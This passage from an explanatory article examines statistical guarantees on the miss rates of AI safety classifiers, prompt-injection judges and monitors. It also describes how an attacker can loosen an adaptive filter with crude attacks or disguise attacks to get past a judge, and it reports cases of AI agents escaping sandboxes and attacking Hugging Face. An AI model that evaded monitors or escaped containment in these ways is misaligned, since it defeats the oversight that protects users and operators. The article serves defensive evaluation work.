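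A budget of 1% therefore requires at least 99 calibration fields of each kind. Kinds with too few examples share a pooled threshold, so the guarantee again holds only on average across them. The method also assumes that individual fields are exchangeable, which is doubtful if one attack changes several fields of the same call.

### The same method for false positives

Harmless examples are much easier to collect, so a limit on false positives is easier to guarantee. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested such a limit on 39,935 public emails, with a target of 1%. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails and flagged a new email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored as high or higher. The table compares this method with a threshold chosen on validation data.

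| Classifier | Distinct scores | False positives, ordinary threshold | False positives, conformal | Bad emails caught, ordinary threshold | Bad emails caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two prompted models gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so an operator has few distinct thresholds to choose from. For GPT-4o, the only threshold that met the target let through nearly half the bad emails, and Bista and colleagues would reject it for this use. When they averaged three randomised answers per email, GPT-4o gave 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2% of the bad emails with 0.5% false positives, at three times the cost.

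The ordinary threshold may look worse here than it has to. An overshoot from 1% to 4% is too large to be chance if the validation and test emails are random parts of the same collection. Ties are a likely cause. There are only 11 possible scores, so a cut at the 99th percentile can flag a whole block of emails with the same score. Requiring at most 1% false positives on the validation set would probably have avoided much of the overshoot, but without a formal guarantee.

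### How the limit weakens under shift

Consider the region of inputs that score below the threshold. If the new distribution of harmful inputs is at most B times as dense as the old one anywhere, that region is at most B times as likely as before, so

expected miss rate ≤ B × 1%.

With B = 20, the limit is 20%, and with B = 100 it is 100%, which rules out no miss rate at all. An ordinary change in inputs can produce a B of 20. If cipher requests rise from 1% of harmful inputs to 20%, a classifier that misses all cipher requests and nothing else goes from missing 1% of harmful inputs to missing 20%.

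If the new harms fall where the old data had no examples, B is infinite and no bound remains. If only some of them do, total variation distance gives a better bound, because the expected miss rate rises by at most that distance. When new kinds of harm are the only change, the distance equals their share of all harmful inputs, which an operator cannot estimate from the calibration data.

Measured shifts in error rates range from small to very large. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, false positives rose to 2.1%, twice the target. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of a similar problem in jailbreak detectors, whose developers often set thresholds on curated instructions that differ from real chatbot traffic. Miss rates can change much more. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) fixed the thresholds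 of three released prompt-injection detectors to give 1% false positives on ordinary prompts. The miss rate then ranged from 1% to 97% across detectors and kinds of attack.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting each calibration example by the ratio of its density in the new distribution to its density in the old one. In their test on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratio raised the 82.2% to 90.8%, though with more variation from trial to trial.

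An operator can in principle estimate the weights for a safety classifier from unlabelled traffic. If the labelling rule stays the same, the density ratio for harmful inputs equals the ratio for all inputs, apart from a constant that cancels. However, the estimated ratio must be accurate for harmful inputs, and the old distribution must cover every region where the new one has them. The malware questions don't meet these conditions, because the old traffic had none and their label is in doubt.

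Even with perfect weights, the method works poorly when the calibration set has few examples of a harm that has become more common. If 10 of the 999 calibration examples are cipher requests and they make up 20% of the new harm, each of the 10 gets a weight of about 20 and the others get 0.81. The 999 examples then provide only about as much information as 215 equally weighted ones. The method also has to reserve weight for the new input itself. A new cipher request has a weight of 20 out of a total of 1,019, or 2%, which is more than the 1% that the operator is prepared to miss. So the system has to flag every cipher request, including the harmless ones.

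Weighting also assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. That paper extends the method to several rounds of feedback, but the weights then depend on how people respond to what they see, and an operator seldom knows how attackers will respond.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, drop the need for a density ratio. The operator fixes the weights in advance, usually with smaller ones for older examples, and the limit becomes

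1% + Σ (share of weight on example i) × dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the data in their actual order and the same data with example i and the new input swapped. Suppose dᵢ is 10% for 500 old examples and zero for 499 recent ones. Equal weights give a limit of 6%, and cutting the weight of the old examples to a tenth lowers it to 1.9%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the result to other losses.

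The bound holds for any data, but its value depends on distances that nobody can observe. The operator also can't discount old data too quickly. A 1% target needs a total calibration weight of at least 99, so if weights shrink by 1% or more with each step back in time, the system flags everything. The method therefore adapts too slowly for a filter that faces a new kind of attack every few dozen harmful inputs.

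### Learning from each mistake

Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 to let errors move the threshold. Their method, in the summary that *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) gives, uses the past error frequency to adjust the next target. Applied to misses, the update after each harmful input is

new target = old target + γ × (1% − e),

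where e is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the target, which lowers the threshold.

With a starting target of 1% and γ = 0.005, the system misses at most 0.01T + 3 of T harmful inputs, even if an adversary chooses every input. While the target is zero or below, the system flags everything and can't miss, so the target never falls below −γ. Adding up the updates then gives the bound. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related method with the same kind of long-run guarantee.

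The drawback is bursts of false alarms. Two misses in a row cut the target from 1% to 0.01%. With 999 calibration examples, the system has to flag everything whenever the target is below 0.1%, and the target takes 18 more harmful inputs to return to that level. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, the system flags about 180,000 inputs in the meantime, nearly all of them harmless.

An attacker can also loosen the filter before a serious attack by first sending crude ones that the classifier catches. Each catch raises the target slightly, so 1,000 catches raise it from 1% to 6%. But the main obstacle is that the update requires the label of every harmful input, including the missed ones, so a miss that nobody discovers does not change the target.

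### Answering "either"

A classifier can avoid some errors by returning a set of labels instead of a single one, as *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) proposes. For a safety classifier, the set would be "harmful", "harmless" or both. The classifier fails on a domain if, for either label, the set too often omits that label when it is correct. Always returning both labels would never fail but would be useless, so the classifier is also trained to keep the sets small.

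In the malware example, any single verdict is wrong in one of the two worlds, but returning both verdicts counts as correct in either world because one of them is right. Someone who knows the customer still has to choose between them, so if malware questions make up 40% of a product's traffic, reviewers receive that 40%.

The guarantee for new domains again assumes that training and future domains come from one meta-distribution, and it can demand an enormous number of them. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers on two or more features, no finite number of training domains is enough without further restrictions. If the inputs of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with the same shape in every domain up to scale, the number needed is of order

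(number of labels)² × (d + log(number of labels/δ)) / ε²,

for d features and a share ε of failing domains. With two labels, δ = 0.05 and ε = 5%, that is about 22,000 domains for 10 features and 6.6 million for 4,096 activations, leaving out a constant.

### Certifying a judge that gives no score

A judge that returns only a verdict has no threshold to calibrate. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, certify prompts instead. In their simpler procedure, a program writes 20 candidate prompts from training data. They then run each prompt on separate attacks and calculate an exact upper limit on its miss rate, dividing the 10% chance of error among the 20 prompts. They keep the prompt that passes the most harmless inputs among those whose limit is below the target.

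Operators whose classifier outputs a score can avoid that division by testing thresholds in order. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first one that fails. Prompts can't be tested this way because they have no order of strictness.

A more elaborate procedure rewrites prompts in rounds, using the results of earlier certification attempts. With unrestricted access to those results, the rewriting could overfit to the certification set, so the procedure reveals them only through a restricted test that keeps the limit valid. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini as judge on BIPIA, a set of documents with hidden instructions.

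| Target miss rate | Procedure | Attacks missed in the test | Harmless documents passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fixed list of prompts | 6% | 84% |
| 10% | Rewriting in rounds | 2% | 58% |
| 20% | Fixed list of prompts | 12% | 86% |
| 20% | Rewriting in rounds | 11% | 86% |
| 30% | Fixed list of prompts | 25% | 88% |
| 30% | Rewriting in rounds | 20% | 86% |

The limits also held when Jawad and colleagues repeated the rewriting procedure on 50 random divisions of BIPIA. At a 20% target, the procedure certified a prompt in 49 divisions, and all 49 met the target, with an average miss rate of 9%. At a 30% target, all 50 met the target. The fixed list produced no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 settings, three of them at the 10% target.

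These are weak guarantees by the standards of a large service. A judge that blocks 14% of harmless documents has a false-positive rate 140 times what Cunningham and colleagues allowed on ordinary chats. Small samples also limit how strict the targets can be. One dataset had 149 attacks for certification, and with 20 candidate prompts, even a prompt that caught every attack could not be certified to miss fewer than 3.5% of attacks.

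The certificate covers one attempt per attacker, drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. Separately, the researchers disguised 30 attacks in up to 100 ways each and counted an attack as successful if any version passed. A prompt certified at 10% let through at most 7% of the attacks, while a prompt from an ordinary optimiser let through 80% after 40 tries. With only 30 attacks, however, a 7% result is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

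### Auditing live traffic

All these methods need harmful examples from current traffic, and the obvious way to get them is to label a random sample of unflagged inputs. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is harmful and reviewers find nothing harmful in 30,000 randomly sampled unflagged inputs. By the rule of three, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1 in 10,000 unflagged inputs is harmful. This bound is about the same as the rate of harm in all traffic, so the audit can't rule out that the classifier misses every harmful input.

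Confirmed catches let an operator put an upper limit on the miss rate. If reviewers also find 90 harmful inputs among the flags for every million inputs, and up to 100 per million could have gone unflagged, the miss rate is at most 100/190, or 53%. Lowering this limit to 10% requires checking about 300,000 unflagged inputs and finding none harmful, and lowering it to 1% requires checking 3.3 million.

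Sampling by score makes better use of the labels. On a day with 10 million unflagged inputs, an operator could label 10,000 of the 100,000 that scored closest to the threshold and 20,000 of the rest. Each harmful input found in the high-scoring group then represents an estimated 10 in that group. If reviewers find 5, the estimate is 50 misses. Spreading the 30,000 labels evenly across all inputs would probably have found none of these. The estimate is unbiased as long as every input has a known chance of selection. But finding nothing among the other 20,000 still allows up to 1,485 misses a day, more than all the harm in the example. A useful upper limit therefore requires assuming that low-scoring inputs are rarely harmful, and well-disguised attacks could make that assumption false.

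Planting known cases costs far less. The operator sends harmful test prompts through the live system and counts how many are flagged. If all 299 of 299 are flagged, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the system misses at most 1% of prompts of that kind. The test covers the whole system as it runs that day, so it can reveal a wrong threshold, truncated input or a probe that no longer matches an updated model. It assumes that the planted prompts are a fair sample of real harm and that nothing marks them as tests. Planted cases can also measure how well reviewers recognise harm. If reviewers catch only 80% of the harmful prompts hidden in their queue, the limit of 100 misses per million rises to 125.

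OpenAI now runs a random audit of this kind on its own agents. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a report on the company's post of 29 October 2026, activation probes screen the agents' activity for deception, unauthorised actions and similar behaviour. A model-based reviewer also checks a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag, because OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misbehaviour. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that internal coding traffic and the training runs of the most advanced models go straight to the reviewer.

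A 5% audit of 10 million unflagged inputs would cover 500,000. If it found no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 6 per million with a perfect reviewer and 12 per million with one that recognises half of them. Using a model as the reviewer makes an audit this large affordable, but the result depends on the model not missing the same kinds of inputs as the probes.

### What developers claim

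Developers' public commitments mostly concern process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes "defense in depth", with four layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any single safeguard. The company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and it delays models that need more time to meet its standards.

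Layers help most when they fail on different inputs. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful inputs independently, together they miss 0.1%. If all three miss the same inputs, they still miss 10%. Testing each layer separately doesn't show which case holds, so an operator who wants to claim the lower figure has to run the same harmful inputs through the whole system and count how many get past every layer.

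OpenAI replayed the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, with its current monitors switched on. Diario TI reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the point when the real attack breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI strengthened the monitors after that attack and ran the replay itself, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a different attack. A new case in September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the monitors detected a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment.

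Written standards don't yet set a number either. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a highly capable system. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. By September, it was still proposing to develop industry standards with other laboratories, voluntarily for now. A safety case could include a limit on a classifier's miss rate, but someone has to write that limit in a form that others can check.

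### A guarantee an operator could defend

With invented figures, such a statement might read as follows.

> Version 7 of the prompt filter, at threshold 0.42, misses at most 1% of harmful prompts and flags at most 0.1% of harmless ones. Each limit holds with 95% confidence and applies to single English prompts of up to 4,000 tokens in the customer-service product, under the current policy. After fixing the filter and its threshold, we tested it on 1,000 harmful prompts, of which it missed 4, and 20,000 harmless ones, of which it flagged 10. We drew both samples at random from the past three months of this product's traffic, with at most one prompt per account. We collected the pool of harmful prompts from user reports, account investigations and random audits, without using this filter's verdicts. The limits assume that future prompts of each class resemble these samples and that our labels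 are correct. They do not cover repeated attempts by people who adapt to the filter, or the miss rate for any single type of harm. This guarantee ends after 90 days, or sooner if we change the filter, the threshold, the policy or the model behind the product, open the product to new languages, tools or kinds of customer, confirm a new method of attack, or find that the filter missed 8 or more of the 300 newly collected harmful prompts that we plant each week.

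The test results support the two limits, since the exact upper limits are slightly lower, at 0.91% and 0.085%. If the true miss rate on planted prompts were 1%, the weekly trigger would have about a 1% chance each week of ending the guarantee by mistake. It would detect a rise to 5% about 98% of the time. The 90-day period is based on a judgement about how fast this product's traffic changes, not on a theorem. Changes to the filter or the model must end the guarantee immediately. Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt, and Jawad and colleagues list a new judge model, a new mix of attacks and new users as reasons a certificate can become invalid.

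Operators could add an alarm for unfamiliar attacks, although the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that the attacks are familiar. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses conformal ranks to compare a stream of attack prompts with each known attack method, and raises an alarm only when none of them fits. A version using only the last 12 prompts detected 45.8% of new methods, and one using the whole history detected 64.8%. Both versions need a stream made up of attacks, perhaps from one suspicious account, and assume that the attacker stays with one method for a while.

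The statement requires 21,000 labels at the start and 300 planted prompts a week, which a large firm can afford. The pool of harmful prompts is the most expensive part and also the weakest. Filling the sample through random audits alone would take about 10 million labels, so most of the pool has to come from reports and investigations, which over-represent harm that somebody noticed. If attacks that nobody notices make up another 5% of harmful prompts and the filter misses all of them, the true miss rate is close to 6%.
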